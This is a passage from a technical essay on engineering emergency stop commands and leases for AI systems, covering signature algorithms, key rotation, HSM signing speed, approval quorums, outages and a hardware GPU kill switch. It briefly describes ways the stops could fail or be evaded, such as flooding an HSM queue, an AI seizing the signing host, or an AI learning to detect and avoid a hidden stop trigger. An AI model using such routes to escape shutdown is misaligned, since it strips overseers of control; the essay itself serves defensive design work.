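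He used Ed25519 for the elliptic-curve half, which was reasonable in June 2026 but now looks doubtful. P-384 or RSA would be a better choice, and SLH-DSA might be better still because it should also resist attacks by a quantum computer.

For most uses of signatures, a rejected message is an inconvenience, but a rejected stop command can mean a failed stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that each algorithm has a 5% chance of becoming forgeable while the verifiers still trust it. Also suppose that in an emergency each signature independently has a 1% chance of being missing or unusable, for example because of a lost key or a bug in the verifier.

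| Verifier's rule | Attacker can forge a stop | Genuine stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 5% | 1% |
| Two algorithms, both required | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Two algorithms, either accepted | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Three algorithms, any two required | 0.73% | 0.03% |

Requiring both signatures makes forgery much harder but nearly doubles the chance of a failed stop. Accepting either does the reverse, and is a particularly poor choice if one algorithm is already suspect. Requiring any two of three signatures reduces both risks. It fits the earlier arrangement of three sites with modules from three vendors if each site uses a different algorithm.

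The three algorithms should not share a weakness. P-384, RSA and ML-DSA would be a bad set because a large quantum computer could break the first two and forge a valid pair of signatures. RSA, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA would be a better set because they have no obvious weakness in common.

For leases the effects swap over: requiring both signatures protects the stop, and a missing signature halts the system.

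### Replacing the key in 10,000 verifiers

Operators need to remove the old public key from the verifiers as well as add the new one. Hurst, writing about certificates, notes that if an attacker can forge signatures under an old root, everyone who still trusts that root is exposed, even if they already trust its replacement. Removing the old key too early is also dangerous, because any verifier that missed the update will ignore the next stop command.

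A safer order would be:

1. Generate the new key and deliver its public half to every verifier.
2. Attach signatures from both keys to every stop command, so that each verifier can check the one it knows.
3. Send each verifier a harmless test command signed only with the new key. The verifier drops the old key once it has accepted the test.
4. Find the verifiers that did not respond, and fix or replace them.
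5. Destroy the old private key after the last verifier has switched.

If verifiers accept a new public key in step 1 just because it was signed with the old stop key, an attacker who has broken the old algorithm can install their own key first and lock the operator out. To prevent this, the operator needs to sign the update with a different kind of algorithm or send a technician to make it.

Several other signatures in the system need the same attention, because a new stop key won't help if an attacker can go around it.

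| Signature | What a forger could do |
|---|---|
| An approver's approval | Help to make up a quorum, so that the HSM signs a false stop |
| The verifier's firmware signature | Install firmware that ignores stop commands |
| The HSM's firmware signature | Install firmware that releases the stop key, given an administrator's access |

The approvers' devices may be the slowest to change. Petersson points out that nobody can add new algorithms to an existing YubiKey 5, so owners who want post-quantum signatures will have to buy new hardware.

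If the manufacturer has wired the key into a chip, none of the five steps is possible. Hurst suggests asking vendors, before buying, how to change the algorithm a device uses to check firmware, and the same question applies to verifiers. A design with three hardwired keys, where any two can retire the third, would not help if all three used P-256, because the same attack would defeat them all.

A chip could instead hold one active key and the hashes of a few reserve keys that use other algorithms. Each hash takes 32 bytes, even for ML-DSA's 1,312-byte public key, and the operator would send the full public key with the first command that needs it. An attacker who takes the chip apart before then would find only the hashes of the reserve keys, not the public keys needed to calculate the private ones. The chip would still need circuits for each algorithm, which are easiest to build for hash-based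 schemes.

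## How long an HSM takes to produce a stop command

Moving a stop key from P-256 to a post-quantum algorithm changes how long each signature takes. Whether that matters depends on how much of the total stopping time is spent signing. The total has eight parts and runs from when an AI system starts doing something dangerous until it halts.

| Step | What takes the time | Does the HSM deployment control it? |
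|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor or a person has to notice the problem | No |
| Decision | Someone has to judge that it justifies a halt | No |
| Approvals | The approvers have to read and approve the command | Yes |
| Opening a session | The host connects to the module and logs in | Yes |
| Signing | The module computes the signature | Yes |
| Delivery | The network carries the command to the verifiers | No |
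| Verification | Each verifier checks the signature and the command number | No |
| Halting | The processes end or the power goes off | No |

Some of these steps can overlap; for example, the host can open its session while the approvers are still reading. The choice of algorithm also affects verification time, but only slightly. In a software benchmark reported in *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), verifying a signature took 46 microseconds with ML-DSA-44 and 300 microseconds with SLH-DSA-128s.

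### Gathering approvals

Suppose the example operator alerts all five approvers at once and can reach all of them. Each takes ten minutes on average to find the approval device, read the command and approve it. If their response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution (mostly quick answers, with a few very slow ones), the expected wait for the third approval is

10 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 7.8 minutes.

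The wait for the first approval is short because any of five people can give it. The second has to come from the remaining four people and the third from the remaining three, so each further approval takes longer to arrive. In about one emergency in 50, the third approval takes more than 20 minutes.

With the same response times, a 3-of-7 quorum needs 5.1 minutes on average and a 5-of-5 quorum needs 22.8. Getting three approvals by phoning each person only after the previous one approves would take half an hour. An operator who keeps approvers on shift, so that they respond in one minute on average, would have three of five approvals after 47 seconds.

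The module checks approvals in negligible time by comparison. Microsoft lists 130 P-256 verifications a second for its Azure Managed HSM service. At that speed, a module would check three approvals in roughly 23 milliseconds.

### Opening a session

The host has to load the PKCS#11 library before it can log in, and on a small device this can take much longer than signing. In the forum thread *Performance of Nitrokey HSM2*, a user of that USB module reported that C_Initialize, the command that starts the library, took about three seconds. The thread quotes 80 milliseconds for an ECDSA signature on a 256-bit curve.

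Logins can also slow down when many clients connect at once, as they might after a network fault disconnects them all. HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* describes this problem on Amazon's newer cloud HSMs. AWS fixed it in December 2025, but customers with clusters created before December 20 have to reset their users' passwords for the fix to take effect. Operators who missed that instruction may still have slow logins.

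Thales' *Latency effects on performance* recommends keeping sessions open in a background service to avoid a login for every operation. For a stop key, this seems to conflict with the lesson of DigiNotar, where the intruder could use keys because they were always active. Per-operation approval removes most of the conflict, because the host can stay logged in but can't sign anything by itself. With an unlocking quorum, the host can still load the library and connect in advance, leaving only the login for the emergency.

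### Signing times and rates

Latency is the time one request takes, and throughput is the number of requests a device completes per second. If a device handles one request at a time, either figure can be calculated from the other. Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Device Specifications* lists a P-256 signature at about 73 milliseconds on an otherwise idle device, which means about 14 signatures per second.

Larger HSMs work on many requests in parallel. A rate of 10,000 signatures a second could mean that each takes a tenth of a millisecond, or that a hundred are in progress at once and each takes ten milliseconds. Manufacturers of these HSMs mostly publish only the rate.

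The table gives signatures per second, taken from vendor documentation. Each range runs from a product's slowest model to its fastest.

| Device or service | RSA, 2,048-bit | P-256 | P-384 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YubiHSM 2 (USB) | 7 | 14 | 8 | – |
| Thales Luna (network appliance) | 1,000–10,000 | 2,000–22,000 | – | – |
| Entrust nShield 5s (server card) | 670–13,614 | 2,085–21,826 | – | 340–2,780 |
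| AWS CloudHSM, three newer modules | 3,000 | 4,500 | – | – |
| Azure Managed HSM, one partition | 900 | 330 | 160 | – |
| AWS KMS, default limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is a limit on requests to Amazon's key-management service rather than a measured speed, and customers can ask AWS to raise it. AWS performs the service's ML-DSA signing inside HSMs certified to FIPS 140-3 level 3. Microsoft describes the numbers for its service as best-case results, although a customer may get up to three times as much when all three of the service's partitions are running.

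Elliptic-curve signing is faster than RSA on most of these devices, but slower on Azure Managed HSM. It was also slower on Amazon's older module type, where AWS lists 500 P-256 signatures a second and 2,000 RSA signatures a second with two modules. A buyer therefore needs the figure for the exact algorithm and model. The NSA's recommended stopgap algorithms take longer than P-256. On the YubiHSM 2, a P-384 signature takes about 120 milliseconds and a 3,072-bit RSA signature takes about 504.

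ML-DSA is slower still on the larger modules. According to Entrust, the basic nShield 5s makes half as many ML-DSA-44 signatures as 2,048-bit RSA signatures, and the top model makes about a fifth as many. The middle model makes 790 a second at all three ML-DSA security levels, which suggests that something other than the arithmetic limits its speed. For its network appliance, the nShield 5c, Entrust (2025) gives the same RSA and P-256 rates and lists ML-DSA as supported, but gives no ML-DSA rates.

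Entrust also lists SLH-DSA for the card but gives no rate, so the software benchmark is the better guide. In that benchmark, SLH-DSA-128s ran at 3.58 transactions a second. Each transaction was one signature and one verification, so the signature took about 279 milliseconds. That is about 1,500 times as long as an ML-DSA-44 signature, which took 0.185 milliseconds.

Post-quantum timings for USB modules are hard to find. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) reports energy measurements from Raspberry Pi boards (small, cheap computers), which are a rough substitute. Signing with ML-DSA-44 used 19–24% more energy than ECDSA on the 32-bit boards and 1.3% more on the newer Pi 4. SLH-DSA used so much more that the results are charted on a logarithmic scale. Energy and time usually rise together on the same board, so a small module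 could probably run ML-DSA at close to its ECDSA speed, unless its chip has special circuits for ECDSA. SLH-DSA would be much slower.

### One command for everyone or one for each verifier

If every verifier accepts the same message, the example operator needs one signature to halt 10,000 systems. Any device in the table can produce that signature in under a second. If each verifier needs its own message, how long the operator waits for the last one depends on the device's throughput.

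| Signatures per second | Time to sign 10,000 commands | Comparable device |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | AWS KMS at its default limit |
| 160 | 63 seconds | Azure Managed HSM with P-384 |
| 10 | 17 minutes | A USB module |
| 3.58 | 47 minutes | SLH-DSA-128s in the software benchmark |

If the HSM signs ten commands a second, the average system keeps running for more than eight minutes after signing starts, so the operator would want to sign the commands for the most dangerous systems first.

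Nonces are the most likely reason to need individual commands. If every small circuit in a chip like Petrie's needed its own signature, 10,000 chips with 1,000 circuits each would need ten million signatures. An HSM that signs 1,000 commands a second would take 2.8 hours to produce them.

Individual commands also undermine several safeguards that suit a stop key. If the module requires three approvals for each signature, 10,000 commands need 30,000 approvals, and nobody can read that many commands. A module limited to one signature a minute would need nearly a week to sign them all. An LMS key that can produce only 1,024 signatures would run out about a tenth of the way through.

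A hash tree avoids most of this. The host collects a nonce from each verifier, hashes the nonces, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. The module then signs one message containing the readable order and the root. Each verifier receives the signature and the 14 hashes (448 bytes) it needs to recompute the root from its own nonce. The approvers see "halt, all clusters" and approve once.

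A verifier that can't supply its nonce in time gets no valid command, so broadcasting a numbered command seems the better default for an emergency stop.

### Waiting behind other requests

A shared module may be busy when the stop request arrives. In the simplest standard model of a queue, requests arrive at random, take varying amounts of time, and go through one at a time in order of arrival. The average time from request to signature is then

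1 / (capacity − load),

with capacity and load both in requests per second. For a module that can handle 1,000 requests a second:

| Load, requests per second | Average time to a signature |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 1 ms |
| 900 | 10 ms |
| 990 | 100 ms |
| 999 | 1 second |

Above 1,000 requests a second, the formula no longer applies, and the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. At 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 requests every second. After ten minutes, 60,000 requests are waiting, and a stop request that joins the end of the queue waits a minute.

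An attacker who can send requests to the module can use this to delay a stop command. If the module already handles 900 requests a second, another 90 a second raise the average response time from 10 to 100 milliseconds, and more than 100 extra requests a second make the queue grow without limit. Fewer requests are enough if each takes more computation. The basic nShield 5s can make 2,085 P-256 signatures a second but only 19 with 8,192-bit RSA. If both use the same processor, one of those RSA requests takes as much processor time as 110 P-256 requests, and 20 a second would overload the module. The attacker would need a login that can use or create an 8,192-bit RSA key.

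Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary* documents a similar slowdown in a real key-management server backed by two HSMs, though the test did not involve signing. With ten simulated users, the server completed 176 operations a second, and 90% of them finished within 73 milliseconds. With 30 users, it completed only 197 a second, and the 90% figure rose to 229 milliseconds. The simulated users presumably waited for each answer before sending the next request, which limited the queue. An attacker could send requests without waiting and make the queue longer.

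Microsoft does not throttle cryptographic operations on Managed HSM, so extra requests probably queue, whereas AWS KMS rejects requests above its limit. AWS's *Request quotas* explains that everyone in a customer's account shares one limit for each key type in each region. A busy or compromised application in the same account could therefore use up the 1,000 elliptic-curve requests allowed per second, and AWS would then reject a request to sign a stop command.

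AWS counts each request against the account that makes it, even if another account owns the key. Moving the stop key to a separate account therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the host that requests the signature also has its own account.

An operator with its own HSMs can reserve one for the stop key. A separate partition on a shared module protects the key but may not reserve processing time for it. The host can also send the same command to all three sites at once and use the first signature returned. Verifiers will reject any later copy.

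### A hardware kill switch with a shared secret key

Forzani's Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), describes a much faster kind of verifier. It is a small circuit inside a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large AI systems. An external monitor sends a 64-byte trigger, and the circuit checks for it in the data the GPU writes to memory. If the trigger is genuine, the circuit disables the GPU or slows it down. Neither the operating system nor the AI model can detect the circuit's monitoring, and the circuit has no software interface that they could use to bypass it.

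The trigger uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, which encrypts a message and adds an authentication tag with a single secret key. The chip stores a copy of that key and a counter for rejecting replayed triggers.

Forzani built the circuit at register-transfer level, the detailed description from which engineers produce a chip, for two GPU designs called TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests of these designs, the circuit authenticated triggers, rejected replays and toggled correctly. The cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Authenticating a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at a billion cycles a second.

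Delivery is a weaker part of the design. Forzani hides the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences that the GPU can decode only by running a language model, which would take far longer than 1.4 microseconds. Delivery also seems to depend on the GPU that the operator wants to stop, because the GPU must decode the trigger before it can reach the memory that the circuit monitors. Forzani found that statistical analysis can detect the sentences and that the decoding looks different from normal activity. An AI system that learned to recognise either might be able to avoid the trigger.

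If each valid trigger toggles the system between running and stopped, an operator who sends a second trigger because the first seemed to fail could restart the system. A command that specifies "halt" is safer because a verifier can receive it twice without changing the result.

If all 10,000 chips share one secret key, the HSM can produce a single trigger to broadcast to them, but a key stolen from one chip compromises them all. Giving each chip its own key limits a theft to that chip, but the HSM then has to work with 10,000 keys and produce 10,000 triggers.

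One HSM may not have room for that many keys. Azure Cloud HSM, another Microsoft service, holds at most 3,200 keys for AES, the most common symmetric cipher, so the operator would need four of them. Alternatively, the module could derive each chip's key from one master key and the chip's serial number. The master key would then need permission to derive other keys, a permission that Clulow's attacks exploited.

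Throughput is less of a concern, because symmetric cryptography is fast. Thales lists 2,000 to 17,000 operations a second on its Luna appliances for AES-GCM, which does the same job as ChaCha20-Poly1305. At those rates, 10,000 triggers would take 0.6 to 5 seconds, plus the time to derive the keys. Entrust does not list ChaCha20-Poly1305 among the algorithms for its nShield 5 modules. An operator with those HSMs would probably have to redesign the circuit around AES-GCM or run custom code inside the module.

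### Deadlines from other fields and from AI law

The international standard for emergency stops on machinery, ISO 13850, sets no single time limit, because a safe stopping time depends on the machine. A related standard, ISO 13855, shows how engineers work one out. A light curtain that stops a machine when somebody crosses it has to be at least

S = K × T + C

from the danger, where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for reaching through the curtain. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a machine that takes half a second to stop needs 0.8 metres plus the allowance.

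An operator could similarly set a deadline for stopping an AI system by dividing the harm the operator can tolerate by the rate at which harm would build up. That rate is much harder to estimate than the speed of a person walking towards a machine, but some cases give an idea of it.

On August 1, 2012, an automated order router malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the router sent millions of orders into the market while processing 212 small customer orders. These resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. At that rate, waiting 0.12 seconds for a P-384 signature on a YubiHSM 2 would allow about 180 more trades, ten seconds of signing individual commands would allow about 15,000, and 7.8 minutes of gathering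 approvals would allow about 700,000.

Knight's biggest delays came before any of those steps. Internal emails sent before the market opened identified an error involving the router, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also faulted the company for having no adequate control just before orders reached the market, such as one comparing the orders leaving the router with those entered. That comparison would probably have exposed the fault within seconds.

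AI has little comparable guidance. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. Congress, sets no time limit for the halt. Its procedure could add delay, because the homeland security secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that an incident has occurred, before ordering a company to act. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose stop mechanism was too slow might avoid a fine by fixing it in that time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responding to its monitor's alerts, described by Axios, is closer to a deadline.

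### Stops that people decide

Suppose a monitor raises the alarm after one minute and staff take five minutes to decide on a halt. The third approval arrives 7.8 minutes later, and delivery and halting take ten seconds. The whole process takes about 14 minutes. Signing with P-384 on a YubiHSM 2 accounts for 0.12 seconds of that, or about 0.014%.

Even the fastest HSM would make no noticeable difference to this operator, but putting the approvers on shift would save seven minutes. The operator can choose the algorithm for security rather than speed, because even SLH-DSA's 279 milliseconds would be acceptable. This assumes that one signature works for all the verifiers and that the module isn't overloaded.

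Fourteen minutes is within OpenAI's 30-minute limit. At Knight's rate, however, it would allow more than 1.2 million trades.

### Stops that a monitor triggers

An automatic stop skips the human decision and the approvals, so the HSM can account for a noticeable share of the total time. If a monitor takes one second to detect a problem and the network takes a tenth of a second to deliver the command, a 120-millisecond signature is about a tenth of the time before the verifiers act. Starting the PKCS#11 library only after the alarm could add three seconds, which would more than triple the total time.

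The monitor's module should therefore have an open session and no other users who could fill its queue. Broadcasting one signed command is still worthwhile even for one cluster, because signing a separate P-384 command for each of 200 verifiers would take 24 seconds on a YubiHSM 2, compared with 0.12 seconds for a single signature.

Even a tenth of a second is too long for some faults. A limit built into the verifier or the equipment it controls can act sooner, and it doesn't need a signature because no message has to cross the network. A trading system could cap the orders it sends at the number its customers placed, and a robot could cut its own motor power when someone comes too close. That leaves signed commands for problems that no fixed limit covers, which a monitor or a person has to recognise first.

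## Availability when the stop is needed

Every timing so far assumes that a module is working and that the host can reach it. Providers usually report this as uptime, the share of all minutes in which a service works. Uptime suits a payment system, which is busy all day. A stop key may do nothing for months and then matter for ten minutes, so a better measure is the probability that the operator can get a valid signature within the deadline, given that an emergency has begun:

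A(d) = P(T ≤ d, given an emergency),

where T is the time from the request to the signature and d is the deadline.

### Why a yearly uptime figure can mislead

An uptime of 99.95% allows about 4.4 hours of outage a year, but the risk to an emergency stop depends on how long each outage lasts. Suppose a halt must be signed within ten minutes. If the 4.4 hours are split into 53 outages of five minutes each, the operator never misses the deadline, because the host can retry until the module comes back. If they come as one long outage, the operator can't get a signature in time for any emergency that starts in the first 4.2 hours.

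The contracts behind these figures also define downtime loosely. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service and Cloud HSM Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promises 99.95% uptime for signing requests from a customer's own application. An outage counts only if more than 10% of requests fail for at least five consecutive minutes, and the customer makes at least ten valid requests in that time. A service that failed one request in ten all year would therefore have 100% uptime. If a stop key signs only a single command in an emergency, a failure to sign it would not count as downtime, because one request is below the ten-request minimum.

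AWS (2022) promises 99.95% availability for CloudHSM clusters spread over at least two data-centre zones, and counts a minute as an outage only if every request to every HSM fails. The agreement excludes network faults outside the service and customers' set-up mistakes, either of which could block a stop. If AWS misses the target, it credits a later bill.

A bigger problem is that the outage and the emergency may have the same cause. If a module is down for a fraction u of the time, and in a fraction q of emergencies the cause of the emergency also prevents signing, the chance of getting no signature is

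q + (1 − q) × u.

With u = 0.05% and q = 0, the chance that the module is unavailable when the stop is needed is 1 in 2,000. With q = 10% (an invented figure), the chance is about 1 in 10, and a more reliable module would barely reduce it. An AI system would cause this kind of failure if it took over the host before anyone tried to stop it.

### Three modules that can fail together

Suppose each of the example operator's three modules is unavailable 0.1% of the time. Securosys' *Appendix I* (2024) promises this level for the company's HSM service, but only to customers who use more than one location. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three modules are down at once is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which amounts to about 0.03 seconds a year.

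Now suppose that 5% of each module's failures have a cause that disables the other two as well. The chance that all three are down becomes

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000. That is about 26 minutes a year, roughly 50,000 times the independent figure. A fourth module exposed to the same causes would not improve it noticeably, but halving the share of common causes would halve it.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 is much lower than the approvers' rate. If each of the five is reachable 90% of the time, the operator cannot reach at least three of them in about 1 emergency in 117. The operator would probably gain more by spending the money for a fourth module on an on-call rota for the approvers.

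### Causes that reach every site

A network fault can cause outages at several sites at once. In August 2026, scheduled work on optical fibre reduced capacity between Google's data centres in Oregon, and automatic rerouting failed to move the traffic elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) lists key management and identity checks among the affected services. In December 2025, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt could not issue certificates from either of its data centres for 45 minutes. Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025) traces this to a network setting that staff had applied improperly to part of the fleet.

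The network path to a key can also fail while the key service works normally. When the database company MongoDB added new network addresses to its systems, customers' firewalls blocked them, which disrupted database clusters that used Azure Key Vault. According to MongoDB's *Issue with Azure clusters with KeyVault enabled* (2025), the company had announced the change six weeks earlier. An operator could cause the same failure by moving the signing host to a backup site whose address the HSMs' firewalls don't allow.

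A host also has to log in, often through a central identity service, and modules in three regions are little use if it cannot log in to any of them. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a surge of requests in February that overloaded such a service in the eastern United States. Automatic retries added to the load, and the routing system then sent the excess to a western region, which also became overloaded. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that an October 2025 failure in Virginia prevented some customers from logging in to the management console in other regions.

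Updating one site at a time limits many faults, but Google did this and still had failures in every region at once in June 2025. According to Google's explanation, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), new code for checking customers' quotas had reached the regions gradually from May 29, but the faulty part ran only when a particular kind of policy record arrived. On June 12, a record with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds, and the checking program crashed everywhere. HSM firmware could also work for months at all three sites and then fail when someone installs the same new approval policy on every module. Policies, like firmware, should therefore be installed at one site at a time, with a test signature at each site before moving to the next.

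When a credential expires, all copies of it fail at once. Pingoru's *Menlo Security incident* (2026) records that a certificate expired on New Year's Day 2026 and disrupted web-security services for a small group of Menlo Security's "Cloud HSM" customers. Giving each site's certificate a different expiry date is an easy precaution.

Finally, an attacker can deliberately hit several sites. On March 1, 2026, drone strikes put two of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS had designed its storage service there to survive the loss of one zone. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) quotes the company as saying storage worked normally after the first zone went down, but errors rose once the second was impaired.

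### Outages of key services in 2025 and 2026

Public explanations of outages vary a lot. Fortanix's *DSM Saas* (2026) reports a failure of the company's key service without giving the cause. ByteHR's *Azure Key Vault Service Incident* (2026), a customer's notice, records an outage of Azure Key Vault in Southeast Asia. The status site IsDown (2026) copied a short notice about OVHcloud's key service, and its *DigiCert one signatures are unavailable* (2026) covers a failure of DigiCert's cloud signing. Google Cloud's *Service Health* history for early December 2026 lists one recent incident for Cloud KMS, Google's key-management service, and none for Cloud HSM. This is only partly reassuring, because customers reach their Cloud HSM keys through Cloud KMS.

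| Date | Service | Duration of incident | Cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Google Cloud KMS, worldwide | About 3 hours | Faulty policy record | Pingoru |
| August 11, 2025 | MongoDB clusters using Azure Key Vault | 2 h 14 min | Blocked network addresses | MongoDB |
| January 1, 2026 | Menlo Security, "Cloud HSM" customers | 2 h 20 min | Expired certificate | Pingoru |
| January 7, 2026 | OVHcloud key service, Sydney | 3 hours | "Unexpected infrastructure failure" | IsDown |
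| February 7–8, 2026 | Azure Key Vault, West US | Up to 20 h 26 min, intermittent | Power failure | Microsoft |
| April 24, 2026 | Fortanix, Frankfurt | 10 minutes | Not published | Fortanix |
| May 8–11, 2026 | DigiCert ONE signing | Up to 3 days | Not published | IsDown |
| August 20, 2026 | Google Cloud KMS, Oregon | 43 minutes | Fibre maintenance | Google Cloud |
| August 25, 2026 | Azure Key Vault, Southeast Asia | 1 h 48 min | Not published | ByteHR |

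At least one of these nine incidents was worldwide, so assuming that 5% of failures are shared may be optimistic. But widespread outages are also more likely to be reported publicly.

In the February power failure, a transformer failed and the generators started, but a control system did not switch the load over to them, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Full power returned after three and a half hours, and storage and computing took much longer to recover. Even with power back, an HSM might need people to unlock it. Thales's auto-activation keeps a login only through power cuts of up to two hours, so a Luna module in the last racks to recover would have stayed locked until enough token holders arrived.

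Key services also differ in how much they depend on other cloud services. CipherStash's *Ongoing ZeroKMS availability issues in us-east-1* (2025) reports that its key service had trouble generating and retrieving keys during the October AWS outage because it relied on another AWS service to run its code. HashiCorp's *How resilient is HCP Vault during real AWS regional outages* says that its key-management clusters in the same region stayed fully operational during a regional outage. This is the vendor's own account, but it supports designing stop keys so that signing needs nothing new from the cloud at the moment of use.

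### Cloned keys, separate keys, stored orders and leases

The operator can prepare for outages in four main ways.

| Design | What can cause a false stop | What can cause a failed stop |
|---|---|---|
| One key, cloned to three sites | Theft or misuse of the key at any site | A cause that disables all three modules, such as a bug in their common firmware |
| A separate key at each site, any one accepted | Theft or misuse at any site, though the operator can retire that site's key alone | A cause common to all sites, or a verifier without the surviving site's public key |
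| Pre-signed stop orders kept offline | Theft of an order | An expired or outdated order, or a safe that nobody can open |
| Leases | An outage that outlasts the leases, or loss of the signing key | An attacker who can keep renewing, or a stock of unused leases |

Cloning a key across all three sites ties them to one vendor, and it cannot be used with stateful signature schemes. Separate keys allow a different vendor and algorithm at each site, which should reduce the share of common failures. If that share falls from 5% to 1%, the chance of losing all three modules falls to 1 in 100,000. But if 1% of the verifiers lack the public key for site B, and B is the only site still working, 100 of the 10,000 systems will not act on the stop command.

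A spare site also needs people who can use it. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, keeps the key at the top of the domain name security system in HSMs, and staff and outside representatives meet for ceremonies to use it. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) explains that the HSMs and other ceremony materials are kept in safes. On February 11, 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony in California, one of the safes would not open during routine maintenance.

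ICANN considered moving the ceremony to Virginia, where it had a complete replica of the facility (Davies, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). But activating an HSM takes at least three of seven smart cards, and the people who control access to the cards travel from all over the world and usually stay for only two days (APNIC, *Drilling for the KSK*, 2020). ICANN scheduled the repair for February 14 (*Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*), and the ceremony went ahead after staff got the safe open. The three-day delay did not harm the domain-name system, but it would have been too long for an emergency stop.

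### Pre-signed stop orders

A pre-signed stop order can be used without a working HSM, even if every module has erased its keys. In January, the approvers might sign "halt all clusters, valid until June 30" and store copies in safes at two sites. In an emergency, someone takes out a copy and sends it to the verifiers from any connected computer.

But anyone who steals the order can halt 10,000 systems with a single use. The operator can reduce this risk by encrypting the order and splitting the decryption key among the five approvers, so that three of them still have to agree but don't need a module.

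Command numbers also complicate the use of pre-signed stop orders. The next drill would make a stored order's number out of date, and giving the order a very high number would block later commands, so it is better for verifiers to keep a separate counter for stored orders. Verifiers that require a fresh nonce can't accept pre-signed orders. Replacing the stop key cancels every order signed with the old one, so the operator has to sign new orders as part of the replacement.

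Stored orders work well as a backup to the modules. If all three modules are unavailable in 1 emergency in 20,000, and the stored order is unusable in 2% of emergencies for unrelated reasons, both fail in 1 emergency in a million. The modules and the stored order both still need a network that can reach the verifiers.

### Leases: the load and the longest time to a halt

Leases can halt even systems that no command can reach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents them as a pause button that would let governments halt AI chips by refusing to extend their licences.

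If N systems each renew every r seconds, and each lease lasts L seconds:

- The signing load is N/r. For 10,000 systems renewing every 60 seconds, that is about 167 signatures a second.
- The longest time to a halt is L, because a system may have renewed just before the operator stopped issuing leases.
- The longest outage that every system survives is L − r, because some systems will be about to renew when the outage begins.

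| Renewal interval | Lease length | Signatures per second | Longest time to a halt | Outage that every system survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 167 | 1 minute | None |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 167 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 167 | 1 hour | 59 minutes |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 2.8 | 24 hours | 23 hours |

The systems always take longer to halt than the longest outage they can survive. If the lease key had depended on the services in the earlier table, a lease that halts everything within three minutes would have caused a false stop during each of the nine outages listed there.

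The signing load is manageable. Azure Managed HSM's listed rate of 160 P-384 signatures a second is just below the 167 needed, but the host could combine each second's renewals in a hash tree and request one signature for all of them.

Restarting after an outage is difficult when many leases have expired. AWS uses leases to decide which of its physical servers can accept new virtual machines. During the October 2025 outage, these leases gradually expired, so AWS could not start new virtual machines, though those already running continued. When the underlying database recovered, so many servers needed new leases that attempts timed out before the system could complete them, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it and took about three more hours to restore the leases, by limiting incoming work and restarting parts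 of the system. In AI systems that halt when their leases expire, a similar delay would prolong a false stop by about three hours.

The HSM must be able to sign a lease for every system in the time that one lease lasts, or some systems will halt. At 160 signatures a second and one-minute leases, it can keep only 9,600 systems running, so at least 400 in a fleet of 10,000 are always halted. With three-minute leases, it could support 28,800.

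Longer leases give staff time to repair an outage, but only if they know about it. SecureAuth once lost its connection to Thales's cloud HSM during weekend maintenance. SecureAuth's signed lists of revoked certificates were valid for about 48 hours, so customers had no trouble until Monday morning. The monitoring system had sent alerts, but to a place the support team did not watch.

Several published designs would make a halt slower or less complete. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests storing several licences on a chip to prevent needless interruptions. A chip with three one-hour licences could run for three hours after the operator stopped issuing them. The proposal also measures licences in clock cycles, so a chip running at half speed would take twice as long to halt, though it would do no more work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible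 AI Development* (2025) would allow a chip to run at reduced capacity after its licence expires. This would make an accidental expiry less disruptive, but a dangerous system could also keep running slowly.

Petrie suggests that a chip's use could require authorisation from several parties, any of whom could stop the chip by refusing. But if three parties must all sign each renewal, and each party's signing service is independently unavailable 0.1% of the time, renewal would be unavailable about 0.3% of the time, or 26 hours a year.

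A sensible design combines a stop command for speed with a long lease as a backup. With 24-hour leases and hourly renewals, the signing load is tiny and systems can keep running through a 23-hour outage, which is longer than any in the earlier table except possibly DigiCert's. The stop command takes seconds to halt the systems it can reach. If the operator also stops renewing the leases, the rest halt within a day. The lease key has to be active all the time, so it should be separate from the stop key.

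### Stopping without a key

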